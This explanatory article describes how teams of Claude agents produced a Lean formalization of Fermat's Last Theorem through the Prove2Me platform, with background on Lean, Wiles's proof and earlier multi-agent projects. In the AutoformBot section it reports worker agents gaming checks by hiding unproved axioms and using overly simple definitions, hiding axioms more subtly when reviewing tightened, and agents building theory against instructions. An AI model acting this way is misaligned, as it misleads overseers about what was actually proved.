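# How Claude agents coordinated to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem

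## Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean and the size of the task

From 7 to 17 August 2026, dozens of AI agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic announced the result on 4 September in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The agents divided the work through Prove2Me, an online platform that tracks which statements still need a proof. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result with more general tools.

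Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published the corrected proof in 1995.

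The agents' task was to formalize a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. By 2026 number theorists had no real doubt that the theorem was true. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra had proposed formalizing Wiles's proof about twenty years earlier. The theorem was the last open entry on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges, which the field had used as a benchmark for two decades.

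### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and it is the most popular system of its kind among mathematicians, according to Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. A very small theorem shows the parts:

```lean
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  sorry
```

The theorem's name and statement come before `:=`, and the proof goes after `by`. The statement here is that adding 0 to any natural number n gives n. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for an unwritten proof. Lean still compiles the file, with a warning, so an author can lay out a long argument first and write the missing proofs later. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, completes this proof because both sides of the equation compute to the same thing.

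Lean turns a command such as `rfl` into a fully spelled-out proof. Its small core, called the kernel, then checks that the result proves exactly the stated theorem. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the author, human or machine. The kernel has had bugs, so Anthropic also ran independent checking tools on the finished proof.

Every proof rests on axioms in the end, and Lean has three standard ones, on which ordinary Lean mathematics also relies:

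- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one may pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: when one sorts objects into classes by some relation, related objects land in the same class.

Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on. A leftover `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom, even if it is thousands of files away from the theorem.

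The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes a Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles, but no proof of it ever will, because it is false: Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement that the agents proved excludes zero with three extra hypotheses, `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c` (Asher, 2026, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*). A person can check at a glance that the final theorem is stated correctly, but somebody or something also has to check thousands of intermediate statements about far more technical objects, and this took up a good part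 of the agents' effort.

### Mathlib, and why the proof is so long

Lean projects usually start from Mathlib, the community library of mathematics already formalized in Lean, rather than from the axioms. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the planning document of a project that Buzzard leads, describes Mathlib as covering most of an undergraduate degree and parts of several master's courses. That includes the definitions and basic properties of elliptic curves and modular forms, the two main objects in Wiles's proof. Much of the material beyond these basics is missing. In an April talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) listed definitions that a full proof would need and Mathlib did not have, and warned that each would take careful planning.

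A Lean proof must include every step, even those a printed proof leaves out because a trained reader can supply them. Citations make a larger difference, because a Lean proof can cite only what somebody has already formalized. Wiles's paper and its companion by Taylor and Wiles total 129 pages, but both rely on decades of earlier publications. Buzzard estimates that a full proof, with the cited results written out, takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages.

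The agents' code is 13 million lines long, of which about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. The remaining 10.5 million come to between 3,500 and 5,250 lines for each page of Buzzard's estimate. Some of that is detail that Lean requires, and some is duplication, since agents working separately often proved the same small lemma. Mathlib had about 2.25 million lines in April 2026, after eight and a half years of work. Sebastian Ullrich (2026), one of the creators of the current version of Lean, counted 60,475 Lean files in the proof and 8,312 in Mathlib.

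### The route of the proof

The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The argument links elliptic curves to modular forms. An elliptic curve is a smooth curve with an equation of the form y² = a cubic in x, whose points can be added together. A modular form is a function of a complex variable with many symmetries, and a whole number called its level describes which symmetries it has. An elliptic curve is modular if the coefficients of some modular form encode how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo p, for almost every prime p. Asher found that the Lean code defines modularity in roughly this way, whereas Darmon, Diamond and Taylor use a more geometric definition.

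The proof is by contradiction, and its large parts are these:

- The Frey curve. It is enough to treat the exponent 4, which Fermat himself settled, and odd prime exponents p. From a supposed solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ one forms the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), named after Gerhard Frey. The points of this curve that give zero when added to themselves p times, together with the way certain algebraic symmetries shuffle them, make up its mod p representation.
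- Mazur's theorem. Barry Mazur's work from the 1970s shows that the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible, meaning that it contains no smaller piece that all the symmetries preserve.
- The Langlands–Tunnell theorem. This concerns the prime 3. If the Frey curve's mod 3 representation is irreducible, then it comes from a modular form.
- The switch between 3 and 5. Sometimes the mod 3 representation is not irreducible enough for the argument. Wiles then brought in a second elliptic curve, with the same mod 5 representation as the first and a better mod 3 one. The second curve is modular by the argument at 3, so the shared mod 5 representation comes from a modular form, and the proof can go on from 5.
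- Modularity lifting, or R = T. This step passes from the representation modulo 3 or 5 to the curve itself. The ring R describes all the suitable ways of refining that representation, and the ring T, a Hecke algebra, describes the refinements that come from modular forms. If the two rings are the same, every suitable refinement comes from a modular form, and so the Frey curve is modular.
- Ribet's level lowering. Kenneth Ribet's theorem of 1990 starts from a modular curve with an irreducible mod p representation and finds a modular form of lower level with the same representation. For the Frey curve the level drops to 2, where no form of the required kind exists. That is the contradiction.

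The lifting step therefore uses the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, either directly or through the switch, to prove that the Frey curve is modular. Mazur's theorem separately supplies the irreducibility, and Ribet's theorem needs both results. Wiles and Taylor proved the modularity, but the argument that it implies Fermat's claim comes from earlier work by Frey, Jean-Pierre Serre and Ribet, as MIT's lecture notes *Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2022) explain.

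These parts became the main branches of the agents' work. They can be proved in any order, as long as their statements stay fixed. For example, one can prove that Ribet's conclusion follows from modularity and irreducibility before anyone has proved either. The branches are very large. Mazur's 1977 paper alone, which Wiles could simply cite, is about 150 pages, longer than the two papers that completed the proof combined. The agents saved some work by proving the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument uses. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that the agents' version of Mazur's result covers only exponents p of 17 and above. The smaller odd primes follow from an earlier Lean formalization, by other mathematicians, of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes.

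### The Imperial College project

A human effort to formalize the theorem was already under way. Buzzard's project at Imperial College London began in October 2024 with a £1 million grant from the EPSRC, a British public research funder, which runs until September 2029. *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's code repository, credits its proof strategy almost entirely to Richard Taylor, in discussions with Buzzard. The proof is more modern than the one the agents used. Lean's website describes it as a "21st century" version, with later ideas by Khare, Wintenberger, Kisin and others, though R = T remains central.

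The project promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, rather than to complete the proof by 2029. Buzzard wrote the grant proposal in 2023, when typical formalization projects covered at most a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematics. He repeated the 1980s limit in *On the ingredients for Fermat*, a talk on the project. During the first phase, the blueprint allows contributors to assume without proof any theorem that appeared in print by 31 December 1989, including Mazur's theorem and a result of Langlands on cyclic base change. Buzzard compares the plan to formalizing the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles, but not the works they cite.

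Buzzard is also using the project to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where human reviewers check every contribution, and he promised the EPSRC a document in which people can explore the modern proof. The agents had neither task, but they built on the project's work. Their opening reduction follows its blueprint, and they adapted 106 files from the project and from the formalization for regular primes.

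In April 2026, Buzzard still could not see a path to formalizing the whole theorem by 2029. AI systems had by then formalized some impressive results, but he pointed out that the definitions they needed were either already in Mathlib or easy to write. When he asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his own route needs, the AI took three attempts to get the definition nearly right. He challenged the field to formalize Mazur's theorem and to define certain moduli spaces (spaces in which each point represents one geometric object of a given kind). Four months later, the agents had proved as much of Mazur's theorem as their argument needed. This was somewhat less than Buzzard had asked for, but it included much of what he thought hard.

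### Why one agent is not enough

An agent here is one running instance of Claude that uses tools and works towards a goal over many steps. It might search Mathlib, write a Lean file, compile it, read the error messages and try again. The harness is the software around the model that gives agents their tools, instructions and shared records. For the August run, Anthropic combined Prove2Me with a harness based on Claude Code, its coding tool. The agents ran on an internal research model that was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and not specialized in mathematics.

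Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. The run used about six billion output tokens, which are the tokens a model generates, including its reasoning. The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Instructions, files, error messages and the agent's earlier reasoning all take up space in it. When the window fills up, the harness has to drop or condense something, leaving the agent with a less complete record of its work.

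At ten tokens a line, a modest guess for Lean code, the finished proof would be about 130 million tokens long. A context window of one million tokens would hold less than one per cent of it, even with no room left for thinking. An agent needs only a few other statements to write most proofs, so it can do a great deal of useful work without seeing the rest.

The difficulty comes from connections between distant parts of the proof. On the fourth day of the run, one agent checked another's estimate that a certain lemma would take a few days. The lemma seemed to concern a minor local condition, but its proposed proof relied on Ribet's level lowering, which the project had estimated would take months. An agent that knew only its own part of the argument could not have noticed this dependence.

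Columbia DAPLab (2026), a lab at the university where Prove2Me was developed, also calls the proof too large and interconnected for any single agent. It says early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated work. Having more agents fill in every `sorry` in a shared set of files is not enough either. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prove2Me*, the paper that introduced the platform, that agents working this way interfere with one another's edits, and that changing one lemma forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it.

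## Earlier teams of agents and the first attempts that failed

Before the August run, Claude had tried to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and failed. Anthropic has published little about those attempts, but other large teams of agents had similar problems in the first half of 2026, and their designers described them in detail. These teams shared their work through Git, which tracks changes to a project's files. Each agent edits its own copy of the files and then merges its changes into a common version, usually called main. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and one of the agents has to resolve it.

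### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a team of 16 Claude agents at Anthropic. Their task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. The compiler had to be able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only the first file, and the second agent had to pick another task. After claiming a task, an agent did the work in its own copy of the project, merged in the others' finished work, uploaded the result and deleted its text file. The next session began with no memory of that one, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes among the project's files. No agent was in charge,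 and each usually picked the most obvious next problem.

The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. It can build Linux for three kinds of processor, although for one of them it needs GCC, an established compiler, to compile part of the start-up code.

The lock files worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass, since each agent could take a different failing test. They stopped helping when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was a single task that still had to be divided. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in that selection, so different agents could look for different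 bugs.

### Thirty thousand agent runs and a textbook

Formalization has an advantage here, because every theorem statement is a task that Lean can check. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project led from FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, that used this advantage to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long. In one week, about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents produced 130,000 lines of Lean and covered all 340 target definitions and theorems. The researchers put the cost at about $100,000, which is a rough estimate because their logs did not record how much input the model could reuse at a discount.

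Sketcher agents wrote the definitions and theorem statements of a chapter, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Prover agents each took one theorem and tried to prove it. Two reviewer agents looked at every proposed change, one for the mathematics and one for code quality. An agent that got stuck could describe the problem in a short text file, called an issue, for a maintainer agent to pick up. Approved changes joined a merge queue, which tested them one at a time against the latest version of main, so main always compiled.

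About 3,500 runs ended with a merged change. Nearly half of all runs were by reviewers, who do not submit changes, so the rate was higher among the runs that could. Roughly half of the input tokens were wasted on runs that the researchers never resumed after restarting the system, mostly because of early technical problems.

The merge queue was one of these problems. By the time a change reached the front, the main branch had often changed and the work no longer fit. The agent then had to update its work and queue again. Some agents eventually gave up and filed issues. This brought in more maintainer agents, whose changes made the queue longer.

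The agents also lost track of each other's work. Three of them separately defined the same type of object, an N-partition, in three chapters. The team later wrote a shared definition to replace these, and for a while all four definitions coexisted. One chapter never switched, because 8,000 lines of code already depended on its own version.

A more serious case involved the Bender–Knuth involutions, a family of maps whose definition takes up five pages of the book. The project had two definitions, and both were wrong. Prover agents kept proving whatever lemmas happened to hold for the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem to the definitions and corrected them.

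Other agents started on theorems that nobody needed. The book mentions but does not prove Kasteleyn's formula for counting domino tilings, and agents began to build the theory behind it, against their instructions.

Finally, the system did not keep track of which tasks depended on which. More than 4,600 runs ended with the agent reporting that something else had to happen first, and the system returned those tasks to the queue. The agents often wrote these dependencies down in issues and comments. Gloeckle and colleagues concluded that a graph of the dependencies should determine when each agent starts.

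### Why shared files are slow in Lean

Any large software project can have a slow merge queue, but Lean makes the problem worse. A Lean file has to import every file whose theorems it uses. Lean saves the compiled form of each file and reuses it until that file, or anything it imports, changes. Here are three tiny files, in which B uses a theorem from A, and C uses one from B:

```lean
-- A.lean
theorem step_one (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by
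  sorry

-- B.lean
import A
theorem step_two (n : Nat) : (n + 1) + (n + 1) = 2 * (n + 1) :=
  step_one (n + 1)

-- C.lean
import B
theorem step_three : (5 + 1) + (5 + 1) = 2 * (5 + 1) :=
  step_two 5
```

Suppose each file takes ten minutes to compile, as a long file of hard proofs might. Two agents start from the same version of main. Agent 1 replaces the `sorry` in A with a proof. Agent 2 needs a new lemma for later work and adds it to A, directly below `step_one`.

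1. Each agent compiles its own copy. Because A has changed, Lean recompiles B and C as well, which takes each agent 30 minutes.
2. Both agents submit their changes. The queue takes agent 1's change first and rebuilds main with it, which takes another 30 minutes.
3. Agent 2's change now conflicts with main, because both agents edited the same place in A. Agent 2 resolves the conflict and compiles all three files again, for 30 minutes.
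4. The queue rebuilds main with agent 2's change, for a final 30 minutes.

The two small edits took 150 minutes to compile, 100 of them for B and C, which neither agent touched. B relies only on the statement of `step_one`, which stayed the same, but as Chen and colleagues point out, Lean recompiles the later files even when only a proof has changed.

More agents do not help, because the queue handles one change at a time. If each build takes 30 minutes, the queue can accept at most 48 changes a day. The August run proved about 30,300 theorems in eleven days, an average of one every 31 seconds. Prove2Me made that rate possible partly by keeping each statement and each proof in its own file.

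### An agent that plans for the others

Several of the same researchers tried to fix these problems in a second system, AutoformBot, described in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026). One long-running agent, the orchestrator, reads the textbook and draws up a graph of tasks, which it revises as the work goes on. If theorem B uses definition A, no agent receives the task for B until the task for A is complete.

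The new merge queue combines all the waiting changes into one batch and builds them together, so eight good changes need one build instead of eight. If the build fails, the queue splits the batch to find the change responsible, accepts the good changes ahead of it and rejects the bad one. Each build still has to recompile everything that depends on the changed files.

Rammal and colleagues ran AutoformBot on 26 textbooks, for about a week each, mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents wrote over 45,000 Lean declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in about 500,000 lines of code. They formalized 71.3% of the 4,007 target statements, doing best on real analysis (175 of 177) and worst on Lie groups (74 of 185). They didn't complete any of the books, partly because the researchers stopped each run once further progress became very expensive.

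The orchestrator's decisions got worse as its context filled up over dozens of rounds of planning. It wrote vague tasks with unhelpful instructions, or silently stopped assigning work on difficult theorems. The researchers called this "orchestrator fatigue". They reduced it by giving some of the orchestrator's work to fresh agents. When a task failed, one of these agents studied the attempt and wrote down lessons for the next worker. After each merge, a separate supervisor process had the affected theorems checked and created repair tasks where needed.

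To see how much each part mattered, the researchers removed the parts one at a time and ran the system on a short book with 39 targets. The table gives the share of targets each version had completed after 600 million tokens.

| Version of AutoformBot | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77% |
| Without the orchestrator's replanning | 64% |
| Without the analysis of failed tasks | 57% |
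| Without the supervisor's checks after merging | 51% |

There were only 39 targets, and the full system finished five to ten theorems ahead of the others, so the exact order may not mean much. The version without replanning was ahead for about the first 100 million tokens, but fell behind once the remaining theorems were hard and the original plan no longer suited them.

The workers also found ways around the checks. Some hid unproved axioms deep in the code. Others gave a difficult object, such as a manifold, a much too simple definition, and every theorem that used the object inherited the error. Stricter reviewing reduced this, but the workers responded by hiding axioms more subtly.

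### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on the same budget, which none of these projects did, though it used smaller tasks. The study tested nine models, each alone and in four kinds of team, on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents. In the third, the agents discussed the task with each other, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with discussion. A team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

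In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post about the study, Kim and Liu (2026) write that teams did much better on work with parallel parts and worse on work in which each step depends on the one before.

Teams gained the most on financial analysis, where a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, because its members could research different sides of a question at once. On planning tasks in Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To craft an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A team might assign one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and then use much of its budget on messages. On web research and office tasks, the best teams improved on a single agent by less than 10%.

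Kim and colleagues later added two more sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. On software engineering tasks, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent completed more than 45% of the time, because they had less room to improve but the same coordination overhead.

These results come from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks short enough for one agent to attempt alone. We cannot tell from them whether a much stronger model needs a team for a proof of 13 million lines. The point about structure is still useful because Fermat's Last Theorem involves both kinds of work. Agents can work on its main branches in parallel, but within each branch a bad definition can spoil everything that depends on it.

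### Claude's first attempts at Fermat

According to Anthropic, the first attempts began well, but the agents soon stopped collaborating effectively. They lost track of the project's state and duplicated work, and according to the Prove2Me project page by Chen and colleagues, they also lost track of dependencies. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of attempts, their dates or the size of the teams, so the attempts cannot be compared closely with the textbook projects. However, Gloeckle and colleagues saw similar problems, with agents repeating each other's work and getting stuck behind unfinished tasks.

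About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. That is roughly 735,000 lines, more than AutoformBot wrote for all 26 textbooks. The agents could evidently write a lot of usable Lean before they had a good way to organize it. Anthropic has not said how much code the agents wrote in total, so we cannot tell what share of it was worth keeping.

Anthropic credits the later success to the switch to Prove2Me. That is plausible given what went wrong before, but nobody has run the same model on the same task with and without the platform. The August run could also draw on code from the earlier attempts. Martin and colleagues report that a newer model succeeded in November with Git and a shared database, so Prove2Me is not the only way to keep a team organized.

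In Anthropic's timeline, the agents started using the Prove2Me platform on Day 1, 7 August, after a launch in the early hours of the morning. The failed attempts came before that and are not part of the eleven days. Some secondary reports mistakenly say that the agents adopted Prove2Me partway through the eleven days, perhaps because the announcement mentions the switch without giving a date.

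## How Prove2Me splits a proof into separate tasks

On Prove2Me, each theorem has its own entry, so agents do not edit a shared set of files. Nobody can change an entry after publication, and an agent can use the theorem in another proof before anyone has proved it. A hard theorem can therefore be split into smaller ones that different agents prove separately.

Shuze Chen, Xiaoyang Lu, Kunal Marwaha, Henry Yuen and Tianyi Peng built Prove2Me. Lu works at Purdue University, Marwaha at the University of Chicago and the other three at Columbia. Peng is also a researcher at Anthropic, and the Fermat run began as his test of how far Claude could get. Anthropic's favourable account of Prove2Me therefore describes work by one of its own researchers.

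Anyone with an AI agent can take part. The owner tells the agent to read a public instruction page. The agent then registers, sets up the right versions of Lean and Mathlib, and asks the owner whether to work on existing theorems or publish new ones. The platform works with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and most other agents that can run commands, and the owner does not need to know Lean or even the mathematics. Chen and colleagues describe the platform as open-source, and anyone may use its theorems in new proofs.

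Work on the platform is divided into missions, each aiming to formalize a particular result, usually from a paper or textbook. In early September the homepage, Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization*, listed 27 open missions and 101 completed ones. DAPLab reported 186 missions that month, but its post links to a beta version of the site, which may explain the difference.

### Cards, proofs and disproofs

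Prove2Me's unit of work is the card, which holds one theorem statement and, later, its proof. A card has three main fields:

- The description explains the theorem in ordinary language.
- The preamble lists what the statement imports, either from Mathlib or from definition files on the platform.
- The formal statement is the theorem in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

An agent can also add subject tags and a link to the source. The platform accepts the card if it compiles in the chosen environment, a fixed combination of Lean and Mathlib versions. The platform keeps environments separate because a proof that works with one version of Mathlib may fail with the next.

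The theorem `step_one`, from the earlier example of three Lean files, would have this formal statement:

```lean
theorem step_one (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by
  sorry
```

To prove it, an agent submits a separate file, in which the theorem always has the name `solution`:

```lean
theorem solution (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by
  omega
```

Here `omega` is a Lean command that settles simple arithmetic with whole numbers.

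The platform then checks whether the proof fits the card by comparing types. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of the number 5 is `Nat`, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The type of `solution` must be exactly the card's statement, and the file may not contain `sorry` or any new axiom. A proof that 5 + 5 = 2 · 5 would compile, but the platform would reject it here because its type is different.

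This test is strict so that any accepted proof can stand in for the card wherever another proof uses it. A card can have several proofs by different agents, and Lean can use any of them. The agent must also upload a plain-language explanation of each proof for human readers and other agents.

Some cards are false. An agent can then submit a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation. For example, somebody might publish a card claiming that subtracting 1 from a natural number and adding 1 back always returns the same number. In Lean this fails for 0, because the natural numbers do not go below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The disproof is short:

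```lean
theorem solution : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

The disproof assumes the claim, applies it to 0 and gets 1 = 0, which Lean can refute by calculation. Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof, so the other agents don't have to trust whoever reports that the card's claim is false.

### Proof-sketches

A proof on Prove2Me can import other cards, including open ones, which nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch. The name suggests something rough, but a proof-sketch is a complete Lean proof of its own card, provided that the imported cards are true. Here is one for `step_two`, the second theorem in the earlier example:

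```lean
import Theorems.Thm_step_one

theorem solution (n : Nat) : (n + 1) + (n + 1) = 2 * (n + 1) :=
  step_one (n + 1)
```

The file has no `sorry` of its own. It imports the card for `step_one`, which still contains a `sorry`, and applies that theorem to n + 1. An agent can submit the file before, while or after another agent proves `step_one`.

In Prove2Me, an agent can use a lemma to prove a theorem as soon as the lemma has been stated, whereas in AutoformBot it has to wait for others to prove the lemma. Definitions still have to come first, because a statement has no fixed meaning until the objects in it are defined.

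Nobody can edit a card or a proof-sketch after submitting it. If an agent could change `step_one` to cover only even numbers, the proof-sketch above, which Lean had already accepted, would no longer work, because n + 1 may be odd. The agent that wrote the proof-sketch might be working on something else by then and never learn of the change. Instead, an agent that wants the weaker theorem has to publish it as a new card, and `step_two` still relies on the old one.

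### Why the pieces add up to a proof

This works only if the separate proofs combine into a proof of the root, the card at the top. For one example, Chen and colleagues state that the main theorem is verified if all the lemmas it imports are verified. The same principle holds, by induction, for a graph of any depth.

The dependency graph has an arrow from each card with an accepted proof to the cards that proof imports. If a card has several accepted proofs, the graph uses only one of them. A proof is complete if neither it nor anything it imports, directly or indirectly, contains a `sorry`.

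The root has a complete proof if the root and every card below it have accepted proofs and the arrows never form a loop.

A card's height is the number of arrows in the longest chain leading down from it. No chain can visit the same card twice, because that would be a loop. There are finitely many cards, so every height is finite, and the proof can use induction on height.

1. If a card has height 0, its proof imports no other cards. The proof contains no `sorry`, so it is already complete.
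2. If a card has a height above 0, every card it imports has a smaller height, since any chain down from the imported card becomes one arrow longer when it starts from the importing card. By induction, each imported card has a complete proof.
3. The importing card's proof uses those cards only through their statements. Each complete proof has exactly the type of the statement it proves, and nobody has changed the statements in the meantime. Lean can therefore use the complete proofs in place of the `sorry` placeholders, which gives a complete proof of the importing card.

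The third step relies on the exact-type test and on the ban on editing. The ban on loops is what gives every card a finite height, and without it the claim is false. Here are proof-sketches for two cards, each of which imports the other:

```lean
-- Proof-sketch for the card one_eq_two
import Theorems.Thm_two_eq_one
theorem solution : 1 = 2 := two_eq_one.symm

-- Proof-sketch for the card two_eq_one
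import Theorems.Thm_one_eq_two
theorem solution : 2 = 1 := one_eq_two.symm
```

The command `.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation. Each file is correct given its import, and every card in the graph has an accepted proof, but both statements are false. Lean normally rejects circular imports, but it would not detect this loop because each file imports only the other card's statement, and the statement files import nothing.

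If the platform marks a card as proved only after marking all the cards it imports, two cards that import each other will never be marked. Someone who later receives only the files and a list of imports has no record of the order in which cards were marked, and has to check for loops directly. This is one reason why a mark on the platform is not yet a final check.

### An example: the Sensitivity Conjecture

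Chen and colleagues illustrate the system with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which concerns how strongly the output of a yes-or-no function can depend on single bits of its input. In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial connected it to a question about hypercubes, which Hao Huang answered in 2019 with a short proof.

The n-dimensional hypercube has a corner for every string of n bits, and an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit. Huang proved that if one chooses more than half of the 2ⁿ corners, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. On an ordinary cube, one can choose four corners with no two adjacent, but if one chooses five, some chosen corner has at least √3 chosen neighbours, and therefore at least two. The Lean version avoids the square root by using the equivalent condition that n is at most the square of the number of chosen neighbours.

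The proof uses a sequence of matrices, in which I is the identity matrix:

```text
A₁ = | 0  1 |        Aₙ = | Aₙ₋₁     I   |
     | 1  0 |             |  I     −Aₙ₋₁ |
```

The rows and columns of Aₙ correspond to the corners of the n-dimensional hypercube. The proof-sketch for the main theorem imports four cards.

| Card | Statement |
|---|---|
| `huangMatrix_entry_abs` | Ignoring signs, Aₙ has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring corners and a 0 for every other pair. |
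| `huang_matrix_spectrum_sorted` | Half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n and the other half are −√n. |
| `cauchy_interlacing_sorted` | If one deletes k rows of a symmetric matrix and the matching columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original. (The card covers the other eigenvalues too.) |
| `max_degree_ge_lambda_max` | If a symmetric matrix has only entries −1, 0 and 1, and is 0 wherever a graph has no edge, then some vertex of the graph has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue. |

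Given these, the main theorem takes only a few steps:

1. Choose 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, and delete the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows and columns from Aₙ.
2. By the interlacing theorem, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ.
3. That eigenvalue is √n, because the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ eigenvalues all are.
4. The smaller matrix has nonzero entries only for neighbouring corners, so by the last card in the table, one of the chosen corners has at least √n chosen neighbours.

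As soon as the platform accepts the proof-sketch, four agents can each take one of the four cards, which involve quite different work. For the eigenvalues of Aₙ, multiplying out the blocks shows that Aₙ² = nI, so every eigenvalue is √n or −√n. The diagonal of Aₙ is zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero, and there are equally many of each.

The proof of `max_degree_ge_lambda_max` starts from an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue λ and picks the vertex v where its entry is largest in absolute value. Multiplying the eigenvector by the matrix multiplies this entry by λ. The result is also a sum of one term for each neighbour of v, and no term is larger in absolute value than the entry at v, so v has at least λ neighbours. The agent working on this lemma doesn't need to compile the main theorem or be told that it is about hypercubes.

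Once the platform has accepted proofs of all four cards, it marks the main theorem as proved without a further submission. If the main theorem were itself a lemma in a larger project, the platform could then mark the results that depend on it as proved in the same way.

The interlacing theorem applies to any symmetric matrix, so later missions can use it too. How an agent writes a statement also affects how easy that statement is to use. The card `max_degree_ge_lambda_max` takes any relation between vertices as its graph, so the agents could apply it to a set of corners without first converting the set to Mathlib's type for simple graphs.

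### How an agent finds its next task

To find work, an agent can start at the root and follow the imports of the accepted proof-sketches until it reaches cards that still need a proof. These are the open leaves. In the example, the four imported cards are open leaves at first. The main theorem already has a proof-sketch, so it is not an open leaf.

After picking an open leaf, the agent can prove it outright, disprove it, or write a proof-sketch that reduces it to other cards. Suppose an agent submits a proof-sketch for the eigenvalue card that imports two new cards, one for Aₙ² = nI and one for the sum of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue card is no longer an open leaf, but the two new cards are, so the number of open leaves rises from four to five. This number can rise even when the work is going well, and it reaches zero only when nothing below the root is left to prove.

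A new agent, or one whose context window has filled up, can ask the platform for the current open leaves and read their descriptions, so agents do not need to remember how the project got this far. Anthropic says the graph was particularly helpful during the Fermat run for "mitigating memory degradation" and for letting many agents work in parallel.

The graph does not show how hard an open leaf is, though. An agent could write a proof-sketch of Fermat's Last Theorem that imports a single card with the same statement under another name, and Lean would accept it even if the agent had made no progress. Anthropic reports that the agents in the Fermat run also kept a shared plan with estimates of how long the remaining parts would take, but some of these estimates were far off.

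Two agents may also pick the same open leaf. That wastes one agent's effort but does no other harm, because a card can have more than one proof.

### Why little needs recompiling

In the earlier example of three files, one agent's proof of `step_one` and another agent's new lemma together cost 150 minutes of compiling.

On Prove2Me, the first agent writes a proof in its own file. Even if this proof takes the full ten minutes to compile and the platform takes another ten to check it, the total is 20 minutes. The second agent publishes its lemma as a new card, which compiles almost at once because it has `sorry` instead of a proof. Nobody recompiles the proofs of `step_two` and `step_three`, because they import only statements and no statement has changed.

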